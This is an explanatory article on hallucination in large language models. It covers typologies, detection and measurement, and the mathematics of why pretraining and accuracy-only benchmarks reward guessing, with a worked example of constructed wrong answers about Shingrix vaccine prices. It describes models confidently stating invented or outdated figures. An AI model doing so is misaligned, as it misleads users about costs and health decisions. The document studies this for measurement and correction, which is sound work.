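# Hallucination in large language models: types, detection and measurement, with vaccine prices as a worked example

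## What counts as a hallucination and how the types are distinguished

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations are slips, such as a wrong year in an otherwise sound answer. Others are fabrications, which match no source, such as a nonexistent study or court case, or a price that no seller ever charged. Researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations, and this matters because two tests that use different definitions will produce different rates for the same model.

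### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product of many single predictions:

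P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The rule for picking a token is a setting, separate from the model. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A higher "temperature" makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and a "top-p" cut-off excludes the least likely ones. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers.

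The probabilities come from a first stage of training called pretraining, which Scott Alexander (2026) describes in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. The model starts with random weights, the numbers that determine its output. It predicts the next token of a real text, and after a miss the training procedure shifts the weights slightly towards a pattern that would have got the token right. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often good. More exactly, the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This penalty depends only on how the text continues, so a false sentence in the training data counts as much as a true one.

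A model learns many facts in pretraining because it needs them to predict text well, as with the word after "the capital of France is". It assigns high probability to facts that recur in the training text, but may learn almost nothing about rare ones. After "the vaccine costs", a model will reliably produce a currency sign and some digits, because thousands of sentences have that form. But if the training text seldom or never gave the price, the probability is spread over many plausible prices, and the model still picks one.

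Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) notes that this can reduce hallucinations where the raters mark down false claims. It can also add hallucinations in which the answer accepts a user's mistaken premise.

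Fluent wording is thus weak evidence of truth. Grammar and tone recur in nearly every sentence of the training text, so a model can reproduce them equally well whether a statement is true or invented. In human writing, fluency and accuracy tend to go together, at least roughly, and readers may expect the same of a model. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive, but concedes that the idea still needs empirical testing. A separate mathematical literature addresses why later training has not removed the errors.

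### From image processing to chatbots

"Hallucination" entered computing with a favourable meaning. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for deliberately adding plausible detail to an image, for instance to turn a blurred face into a sharp one. Later work on image captioning and object detection applied the word to errors in which a system reported objects that were not in the picture. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) trace this change in *AI Hallucinations*.

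Machine translation researchers adopted the term "hallucination" for an extreme kind of failure. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022) describes hallucinated translations as fluent sentences that are barely related to the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) places them at the extreme end of the range of translation errors and distinguishes detached outputs, which are disconnected from the source, from oscillatory ones, which repeat themselves. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes hallucinations as much rarer in translation than in other text-generation tasks and hard to observe on clean input. Under this narrow definition, one wrong digit in a translated price list would be a mistranslation but not a hallucination.

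Summarisation research used a much broader definition of hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it, even one name, lacked support in the document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave what it called the most inclusive and standard definition: generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided.

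That definition presupposes a source, but people often ask a chatbot a question without supplying one. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the word spread to medicine, law and other fields, where people used it for falsehoods in general. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023 and read through the results by hand. Of 3,753 records, 333 defined AI hallucination or took a definition from another paper. The reviewers found no agreed definition, and some of the characteristics that different authors listed contradicted one another. The count of 333 is probably low, because a Google Scholar search returned 17,000 records and the reviewers could screen only 89 of them.

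### Errors against a source and errors against the world

Maynez and colleagues also supplied the oldest typology still in wide use, which sorts hallucinations by where their material comes from. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an *intrinsic* hallucination, because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article but the system combined them wrongly. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. This is an *extrinsic* hallucination, because the article mentions no Nigel.

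Ji and colleagues extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to dialogue, translation and other tasks, and changed its meaning. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. They call it extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, as when a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article does not mention China. These definitions usually lead to the same classification as those of Maynez and colleagues, but not always. Maynez and colleagues classed the phrase "former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" as intrinsic because it rearranges the article's own terms, though they noted that the article does not confirm it either way. The phrase is therefore extrinsic under the definition Ji and colleagues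 use.

An extrinsic hallucination can also be true. One system dated the London election to 2016, which was correct, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues called such cases factual hallucinations and measured how common they were. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported passages in summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries from different systems and one by the BBC's journalists. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. These rates come from 2020 systems on an unusually demanding task, so they are weak evidence about current models. The journalists' own summary of the Goldsmith story also gave the year 2016, so under a strict reading of the definition, it contained a hallucination too. Maynez and colleagues concluded that true additions are acceptable in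 a summary. Ji and colleagues reported that other researchers were more cautious, because a reader cannot check such additions against the source.

For chatbots, a different pair of categories has become more common. A *factuality error* is a false statement about the world. A *faithfulness error* contradicts the text the model was given or lacks support in it. A chatbot that is given no document and dates the Ebola vaccine's approval to 2021 makes a factuality error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a faithfulness error with a summary reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the vaccine, when the original article reported that the agency approved it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) based its classification on this distinction, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still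 uses it.

Both of these surveys also place ignored instructions under faithfulness. In the 2023 survey's example, a user asks the model to translate an English question about the capital of France into Spanish, and the model answers the question instead. *HAD* (2025), which has eleven fine-grained categories, splits these failures into doing the wrong kind of task and doing the right task but missing a requirement such as length or tone. Cherif makes ignored instructions a main category, "instruction hallucination", alongside factual and faithfulness errors. Counting them as hallucinations is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the term, because an answer can exceed a word limit without saying anything false. A hallucination rate that includes such answers partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

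Factuality and faithfulness are answers to two separate questions, so a statement can fail on either count or on both.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text supplied** | No error: the summary repeats the article's correct date of 2019 | Factuality error only: the summary repeats an article that is itself wrong |
| **Not supported by the text supplied** | Faithfulness error only: the summary adds the correct year 2016 | Both: the article gives 2019 and the summary gives 2021 |

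Shao's example for the upper right cell is from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, which writes a summary above the search results, presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A model that copies a vaccine price from an outdated list makes the same kind of error, and a test that compares its answer only with that list will not catch it.

The table also shows why the older and newer pairs of terms are not interchangeable. *A comprehensive taxonomy* groups intrinsic errors with faithfulness and extrinsic errors with factuality. The year 2016 does not fit this grouping, since it is extrinsic, unfaithful and true. The same survey acknowledges that researchers are still working out the categories, as the overlapping schemes show, and calls for a common scheme. Some researchers have instead developed schemes for a single use. Lin, Yao and colleagues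 (2026), in *HalluPeer*, judged the general distinctions too coarse for errors in scientific peer review, such as a wrongly reported number or a false claim that a baseline is missing, and built a tree of 265 types.

Finer categories still require judgement. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), which reports on a competition in detecting hallucinations, concluded from the competition's data that hallucination is a matter of degree and that people disagree about what counts as one. Any hallucination rate based on human labels therefore reflects some disagreement among the labellers.

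### A strict definition and a re-elicitation test

The typologies above sort an error by what it conflicts with. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose sorting it by what happens when someone asks the model again. They define a hallucination more narrowly, as a confident wrong answer, where "confident" means only that the response does not openly express uncertainty. This excludes hedged wrong guesses and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer or writes that it does not know. They use this definition because a flat assertion, unlike a hedge, does not warn the reader to check.

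Their test needs a question with a known correct answer and runs as follows.

1. Put the question to the model in its original wording. If the answer is correct, the test ends.
2. If it is not, ask again under other conditions: paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different decoding settings.
3. If any of these attempts produces the correct answer, label the question a *semantic illusion*.
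4. If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, label it *expressed uncertainty*.
5. If every response is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, label it a *confabulation*.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a language model may give the wrong vaccine price when a question is worded one way and the right price when it is worded another way, so the correct figure is recoverable from the model. With a confabulation, none of the wordings tried produces the correct answer, and Kim and colleagues infer that the information is probably missing or out of reach. A better prompt may therefore fix a semantic illusion, while a confabulation is likely to need outside information or retraining. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated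 fourteen published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, corrections succeeded far more often on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

How many paraphrases does the test need? Kim and colleagues ran it on two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions that the models had to answer from memory. They wrote 30 paraphrases per question with the help of AI tools, then drew smaller subsets and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool. At about ten paraphrases the agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels were also steadier than the wording. Llama's responses matched word for word only 34% of the time across conditions, but the labels agreed 85% of the time. To make sure that the paraphrases were not leaking answers, the researchers measured how much each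 one raised the probability of the correct answer compared with the original question:

ΔI = log P(answer | paraphrase) − log P(answer | original question)

The difference centred near zero for semantic illusions and confabulations alike.

Stable labels can still mislead. Kim and colleagues point out that further attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on the share of questions whose answers the model can't produce. The semantic illusion label can also mislead, because it requires only one correct answer, which may be luck. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only about 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama about 13%. A model that guesses among a handful of candidates could do as well. Lucky answers are more likely on yes-or-no questions than on questions that ask for a price to the cent,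 which is hard to guess.

Another difficulty is that the procedure labels questions, whereas the definition concerns answers. Suppose a model answers the original question wrongly and without hedging, answers none of the paraphrases correctly, and on one of them says it does not know. The procedure labels the question as expressed uncertainty, so the unhedged wrong answer that a user would have received no longer counts as a hallucination. When all of Kim and colleagues' instructions asked for an answer only, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if unsure, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A reported share of confabulations is therefore hard to interpret without the list of instructions used.

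Kim and colleagues also examined how other researchers define hallucination, using 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error however the model expressed it, 21% as unfaithfulness to a supplied text, and 4% as inconsistency within a single response. In 15% of the papers, the conclusion was that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those papers (11% of the 91) had not tested whether the errors persisted when the wording, instructions or decoding settings changed.

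They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new taxonomy. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small and consists of volunteers, so the exact proportions are not very reliable, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be explained by who chose to reply. In many papers, a model that admits ignorance may therefore score the same as one that invents an answer, which affects comparisons of published rates.

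The new labels conflict with an earlier use of "confabulation". In a widely cited 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and treats a wide spread of meanings as a warning sign. Kim and colleagues regard inconsistency across samples as the mark of a semantic illusion, and reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist. The two senses are nearly opposite, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, but they overlap in one case. If a model gives a different invented price each time and never the right one, it confabulates in both senses. If it gives the same wrong price every time, it confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense. If its answers vary and are occasionally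 right, it confabulates only in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

### The dispute over the word

Some of the sharpest objections to the term "hallucination" come from psychiatry. According to Maleki and colleagues' summary, Østergaard and colleagues argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that the word is a misnomer, because a language model has no sense perception and its errors arise from data and prompts. They also called it stigmatising because it links a fault in machines to a symptom of mental illness. Ji and colleagues had defended the comparison, arguing that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text likewise seems natural and is hard to spot at first glance. The comparison is loose, since a person who hallucinates is the one deceived, whereas hallucinated text deceives its reader.

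"Confabulation" is the clinical term for false memories that fill a gap without any intent to deceive. It avoids the reference to perception but, as Maleki and colleagues note, still refers to illness. It also now has the two technical senses just described. Maleki and colleagues prefer "fabrication", among other terms, and many researchers seem to agree. A 2024 study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues covered 103 publications and 171 practitioners, and Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of the researchers favoured "fabrication". According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the same study found a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected experience it. "Fabrication" describes an invented study or product well, but it fits poorly when a model gives a vaccine price that was correct last year, because nobody invented that figure.

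The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 for using the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. The term fits the pretraining objective, but it fits later training less well because human raters may mark down false answers.

Alexander proposes the term "guess". He compares a model to a student who doesn't know the answer to a test question but writes something down because a blank is sure to earn nothing. In his account, the model guesses because training rewards lucky guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. The claim that wrong guesses go unpunished is too simple, since pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that actually follows. But pretraining doesn't give the model the option of leaving a blank, and on this point the comparison holds. "Guess" works less well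 for faithfulness errors, where the model contradicts a correct answer in the supplied text.

Others object mainly to how people apply the metaphor. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in a December 2023 post, reproduced by Willison (2023), that hallucination is all that language models do, and that people use the label only when the result turns out to be false. This fits how the models work, since they predict true and false sentences token by token in the same way. It also implies that identifying a hallucination requires something to compare the sentence with.

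Mike Caulfield, who writes on digital literacy, argued in September 2025 that the word "hallucination" once referred to something specific and strange, claims made up out of nothing, but has become almost worthless now that people apply it to any error or imperfect summary. His example was a search tool that had correctly summarised web pages that were wrong. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that people often misapply the term this way.

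Willison had faced the same objection nine months earlier, in December 2024, when he called an error in Google's AI Overview a hallucination. The Overview had described a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* and given a release date, but the film did not exist, and the details came from a wiki of fan-written ideas. Readers protested that the model had done its job by summarising the pages it received. He conceded that this was not a classic hallucination, in which a model produces false information purely from its weights, but he kept the word for the product as a whole because it was making untrue statements about the world. On that view, whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on whether one is assessing the model or the service built around it, and someone who looks up a film or a price sees only the service.

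## A worked example: wrong answers about the price of a vaccine

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what one dose of Shingrix costs in the United States. Shingrix is a shingles vaccine from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), and adults take it in two doses. The question has several correct answers because different buyers pay different prices, and those prices change over time. A wrong answer may be an old price, a price for another buyer or another product, or a number with no source.

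There appears to be no published case of a chatbot inventing a vaccine price. Chatbots have given wrong prices for other products. For example, *Trustful LLMs* (2024) includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o misquoted the price of a Microsoft 365 subscription. Chatbots also get facts about vaccines wrong. The models tested in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* correctly answered an average of 78.7% of questions about shingles vaccines. But *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues, 2026) found no fabricated information in eight chatbot conversations. The chatbot answers below are therefore made up, but the reference prices are real.

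### Several correct prices for one dose

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes two prices for each vaccine it lists. The contract price is what public programmes pay under CDC's contracts, and the private-sector price is what manufacturers report for private buyers. The adult table in CDC's *Pediatric/VFC Vaccine Price List* (2026), dated 3 August 2026, lists Shingrix in packs of ten single-dose syringes at a contract price of $135.412 per dose and a private-sector price of $242.667 per dose. This example uses those two figures as the reference. CDC's website dates its latest price review to 1 November 2026, so a test of answers from after that date should use the newer list.

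Only immunisation programmes that receive certain CDC funds can buy at the contract price. According to CDC (2026), these are state health departments, some large city programmes, and some current and former US territories. Private citizens, doctors and clinics cannot buy directly through the contracts. Manufacturers report the private-sector price once a year, and CDC publishes it for general information and refers questions about it to the manufacturers. It is therefore not a record of sales, and a particular clinic may pay more or less.

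Even "the contract price" can be ambiguous. CDC's August lists show Gardasil 9, a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), at $275.013 under the children's contract and $206.05 under the adult contract, for the same pack with the same product code. The private-sector price is $329.09 in both tables. Shingrix is a simpler test case because it appears only in the adult table.

A clinic's charge differs from both of CDC's figures. EIPH's *Clinical Services Fees* (2026), from a public health district in eastern Idaho, lists Shingrix at $237 from 1 August 2026. The district adds $35 for the first injection at a visit and takes $10 off for cash, so a single dose comes to $272, or $262 in cash. The $237 is probably the price of one dose, although the entry reads "2 Dose Series". If it covered both, each dose would cost $118.50, less than public programmes pay, and the district's table from May,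 EIPH's *Adult Vaccine Fees* (2026), listed its vaccine prices under the heading "Vaccine Cost Per Dose".

Other sellers set their prices differently. Sedgwick County's *Vaccine Prices*, from a health department in Kansas, includes the injection fee in each price, so its figures are not directly comparable with Idaho's. Oregon's state programme caps prices, and its *Vaccine Costs by Dose for Billable Clients* (Oregon Immunization Program, 2026) set the limit for Shingrix at $215.29 per dose from January to June 2026.

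Many patients pay none of these amounts. According to the manufacturer's page *$0 FOR ALMOST EVERYONE*, patients pay $0 for Shingrix under Medicare Part D, the drug coverage in the federal insurance programme for older people, and privately insured patients typically pay nothing either. Federal law requires commercial health plans to cover all vaccines that the government's advisory committee recommends, according to a presentation at the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026). But Sedgwick County does not accept Medicare Part D, so a patient who would pay nothing at a pharmacy could have to pay the full charge there.

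The price also depends on the country. *Post-Marketing Surveillance of Adverse Events for the Recombinant Zoster Vaccine* puts the price of Shingrix in China at about $230 per dose. *Herpes Zoster Vaccination* reports reimbursement rates for shingles vaccination of 35% in France and 100% in Germany for the groups each country covers.

Finally, the listed prices change. CDC (2025) gave Shingrix a contract price of $124.558 and a private-sector price of $215.508 in October 2025, and the March 2026 edition of CDC's *Adult Vaccine Price List* had the same figures. By the July edition (2026), they had risen to their August levels, up 8.7% for the contract price and 12.6% for the private-sector price. The July list also had a syringe in place of the single-dose vial, so the March and July prices are for different packages. Gardasil 9, however, had the same private-sector price in August 2026 as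 in October 2025, so an answer giving that price in October 2025 would still have been correct.

### What each wrong answer matches

Now suppose the question is more exact: what was the private-sector price of one dose of Shingrix in the United States in August 2026? The table sorts seven constructed answers, each stated without a hedge. A minus sign means the answer was too low.

| Constructed answer | What it matches | Kind of error | Size of error |
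|---|---|---|---|
| $140 | The private-sector price in April 2018 | Out of date | −$102.67 (42.3%) |
| $135.41 | The contract price in August 2026 | Wrong buyer | −$107.26 (44.2%) |
| $237 | One Idaho clinic's charge | One seller's price given as the national figure | −$5.67 (2.3%) |
| $329.09 | The private-sector price of Gardasil 9 | Wrong product | +$86.42 (35.6%) |
| $185 | No listed price for Shingrix | Apparent fabrication | −$57.67 (23.8%) |
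| $242.67, less a refund that does not exist | The correct price | Fabricated discount | None on the price |
| $242.67 per dose, $425.33 for two | The correct price per dose | Wrong arithmetic | −$60.00 on the total (12.4%) |

All seven answers contain a factuality error, but only the $185 price and the refund look like fabrications. The others start from real figures. How serious each mistake is and how to correct it depend on what went wrong.

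The $140 answer was correct in 2018. A model could repeat it because its training text contains many pages from the vaccine's early years, or because a search tool returned an old page. If the model has only the old price, it needs a newer source.

The answer "Shingrix costs $135.41" misleads a private buyer, but it would be true if it specified that public programmes pay this price under CDC's contracts. Similarly, the $237 answer would be correct, before the injection fee, if it named the Idaho clinic.

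The answer $329.09 is a real price from the right column, but it is for the wrong product. A model reading CDC's adult table could make this mistake by taking the figure from the Gardasil row, in which case the answer would also be an intrinsic faithfulness error.

The figure $185 does not appear in CDC's lists for October 2025 or March, July and August 2026, for Shingrix or any other vaccine. The nearest figure in the August lists is $184.185, the contract price of Vaxneuvance, a pneumococcal vaccine. A mix-up with that vaccine is possible, but it is a weak explanation because $184.185 rounds to $184.

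A claim about a refund is harder to check than a price. Suppose the model gives the correct price of $242.67 and adds that GSK refunds $75 after the second dose. CDC's lists do not cover discounts, so a checker would have to search the manufacturer's pages, and could report only that no such refund turned up. The claim also sounds plausible, since some sellers do offer discounts, such as the Idaho district's $10 for cash. A test that scores only the price would mark this answer as fully correct.

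The wrong total, by contrast, is easy to catch without a price list, because twice $242.67 is not $425.33. Published sources contain such mistakes too. MedicalCostInfo (2026), a website that names no author, gives the cost of Shingrix without insurance as $150 to $250 per dose and $300 to $400 for both doses. Doubling the first range gives $300 to $500, so a model that copied this page faithfully would repeat the error.

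### How large the errors are

The table uses two measures. The dollar error is the answer minus the reference price. The relative error is the size of that difference as a share of the reference price:

relative error = |answer − reference| ÷ reference

For the outdated price, this is |140 − 242.667| ÷ 242.667, or about 42%. For the apparently invented price, $185, it is about 24%, so that price is much closer to the truth than the outdated one, which was once correct. The least accurate single-dose price in the table is $135.41, a current figure from an official list. A number's origin does not show how far it is from the truth, and a count of fabrications alone would leave out the three largest errors in the table.

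Relative error does not show what a mistake costs the buyer. At the August private-sector price, two doses cost $485.33. Someone who relied on the $140 answer would expect to pay $280 and be about $205 short. With the $185 answer, they would expect to pay $370 and be about $115 short. With the $329.09 answer, they would set aside about $173 too much, which seems harmless unless the higher price puts them off vaccination.

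These totals assume that both doses cost the same. CDC recommends the second dose two to six months after the first (Leung, Gray and colleagues, 2021, *Recombinant Zoster Vaccine (RZV) Second-Dose Completion in Adults Age 50‒64 Years*), and the price can change in between. A buyer who paid the private-sector price in March 2026 and again in July would have spent $458.18. An answer of $485.33, the correct total at the August price, would have overstated that buyer's total by about $27.

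The choice of reference price can also reverse the ranking. A state health department needs the contract price, which is $135.412. The outdated private-sector price of $140 is 3.4% above that and $185 is 36.6% above it, so the outdated price happens to be the better answer. The error also depends on the date. An answer of $185 was 14.2% below the private-sector price in March 2026 and 23.8% below it in July, though the model had not changed.

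Relative error is undefined for an insured patient who pays nothing, because the formula divides by zero, but the dollar error can still be calculated. If the patient was told to expect to pay $185, the error is $185, and the patient may have put off the vaccination for no reason.

### Whether a wrong price was invented or copied

In a constructed example, the writer can stipulate that the model invented the $185 price. Someone checking a real answer cannot assume this, because the sentence "Shingrix costs $185 per dose" would read the same wherever the price came from.

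The model may have learned no price and produced plausible digits after the dollar sign. It may also have repeated an old price. The private-sector price rose from $140 in April 2018 to $215.508 in October 2025, and may have been close to $185 at some point in between. The figure could also have come from a poor source. MedicalCostInfo gives a range of $150 to $250, and a model trained on that page might have produced a single figure within the range. Or a pharmacy may once have charged exactly $185 and posted the price online.

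If the chatbot searched the web, its operator's logs can narrow down the cause. If one of the retrieved pages gives $185 for Shingrix, the model copied the figure, and the fault is in the page or the choice of page. If the pages give only a range, the model made the answer more precise than its sources supported, which is a faithfulness error. If they give no price, the model did not get the figure from the search.

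The evidence is weaker for a model that answers from memory. An outside checker would need the training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Even if that data included a page with the figure $185, this would not prove that the model had learned the price from that page.

Asking the question again only partly helps to explain a wrong price. Varying answers suggest a guess, but a model that answers $185 every time may have learned the number from a poor page or may consistently favour the same guess. The re-elicitation test of Kim and colleagues cannot settle which, because it checks for the correct price rather than for the source of the wrong one.

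A link in the answer doesn't prove where the price came from either. Laily and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes linked to real but irrelevant pages, including a measles study offered as evidence on the HPV vaccine. So without further evidence, the safest description of $185 is "matches no price found", with a list of the sources searched. The label "fabrication" is always somewhat provisional, because a wider search might find a match.

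### A scoring protocol for price questions

A price test can avoid most of these ambiguities if the tester settles a few points before collecting answers. The protocol below uses Shingrix but would work for any product with a published price.

1. Name the product and its presentation, meaning the form and package in which it is sold. For the August reference price, this is Shingrix in a pack of ten single-dose syringes, with the product code 58160-0849-52. State the unit as well. The same private-sector price is $242.67 per dose, $485.33 for a two-dose course and $2,426.67 for the pack.

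2. Name the buyer and the country. "What does Shingrix cost?" has too many correct answers, whereas "What is the US private-sector price per dose on CDC's list?" has one. If the test is meant to imitate ordinary users, who seldom ask so precisely, accept any correct price that the answer labels properly, including $0 for a patient with full coverage. Do not accept a string of unlabelled prices just because one of them is right.

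3. Fix the date of the reference price and record the date of each answer. Save a copy of the price list too, because web pages move. Some of the CDC links that chatbots gave Laily and colleagues in February 2025 no longer worked when the researchers analysed the answers.

4. Decide how to treat models that cannot search. A model whose training data ended in March 2026 had no way to learn the July price. Its answer of $215.51 would be 11.2% too low in August, and a user would be right to call it wrong. But a second mark, against the price at the end of the training data, shows whether the model had learned a price that later changed or had never learned the right one.

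5. Choose the tolerance in advance and test it against other prices on the list. A tolerance of 5% would accept the Idaho clinic's $237. Even 1% is too loose here, because it would accept $240.623, the private-sector price of Vaxneuvance. Fifty cents either way accepts both $242.67 and the rounded $243, and no other price in CDC's August lists. Since "about $240" may be good enough for someone planning a budget, report the dollar and relative errors alongside the pass mark.

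6. Mark each further claim on its own. A correct price per dose should not earn credit for a wrong total or a nonexistent refund, and an error in the total should not erase credit for the price.

7. Compare each wrong price with the other column, older lists, other products and sellers' published charges. Record any match and, where there is none, which sources were checked. An exact match with an old or neighbouring figure suggests how the error arose, though it may be a coincidence.

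8. Count abstentions separately from correct and wrong answers. "I don't have a current price, so please ask a pharmacy" is an abstention. "Perhaps around $185" is not, because it gives a figure, and it fails on price. Record the hedge anyway, so that the results can be compared with tests that treat hedged errors differently.

9. Give the citation its own mark. It passes only if the page exists and shows the stated figure for the same product, presentation, buyer, country and date. A correct price can come with a link that does not support it, and a wrong price with a link that does, as when a chatbot quotes an outdated page accurately but presents the price as current. The date requirement fails that second citation, and the tester should also note that the figure does appear on the page, because this identifies the source of the error.

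## Why models state facts they do not have: the mathematical argument

A model that has never seen the price of a vaccine tends to produce a number instead of replying that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known mathematical account of why. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true, and that the tests used to judge finished models then reward guessing. In April 2026 they published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which adds an experiment.

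### The "is it valid?" problem

The claim about pretraining needs a proof because some language models never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats true training sentences word for word. But both fail to do what pretraining aims for, which is to match the probabilities of the training text as a whole. A model that matched them perfectly would not err either, but training it would require an impractically large amount of data.

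Kalai and colleagues start with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task that seems easier than writing. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" can count as valid. They assume that the training text contains only valid statements. A judge labels each statement in a mixture "valid" or "error". Half the statements come from the training text's distribution, and half are picked uniformly at random from E. The share of wrong labels is the misclassification rate, err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".

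Any language model can act as this judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the label is "valid". Otherwise it is "error". The theorem links the quality of these labels to err, the rate at which the same model generates errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.5%.

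The last term, δ, measures a weak form of calibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates the statements it rates above the threshold, taken together, and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining should make δ small, because if the model generated these statements too often or too seldom, multiplying all their probabilities by one common factor would reduce the training penalty, and training would not yet have reached a minimum. A small δ does not require knowledge, since a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

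The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. The judge accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|. Generated errors of this kind are therefore at least twice as frequent as the misclassifications.
2. The judge rejects a valid statement. Suppose that statements rated at or below the threshold make up a share q of the training text. The model must generate low-rated statements about equally often, to within δ. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. Valid statements are half of the mixture, so q is twice the misclassification rate from this kind of mistake.

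Adding the two cases gives the inequality. Suppose, for example, that a vaccine has 1,000 plausible prices, one of them correct, and a model with no information spreads its probability evenly. Each price gets 0.001, just under the threshold of 1/999, so the judge rejects them all. Because it rejects the correct price, it misclassifies half of the mixture. The bound is then 1 − 1/999, or 99.9%, and the model's actual error rate is 999 in 1,000.

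A version of the theorem that covers questions has the same form. It uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong answers for any question.

### Facts that appear only once

Validity is easy to judge in areas such as spelling, which follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues model the harder case, where there is no pattern, as "arbitrary facts". In their model, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of candidates and independently of all other answers, so studying other questions does not help. The model's output cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so those answers could just as well be picked after training ends. The judge can therefore do no better than a coin toss on them.

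A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how much of the text consists of such unseen facts. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. Removing one statement at random from a collection of price statements shows why. The statement's product is missing from the rest exactly when the collection mentioned that product once.

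The result for arbitrary facts combines this estimate with the main theorem. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

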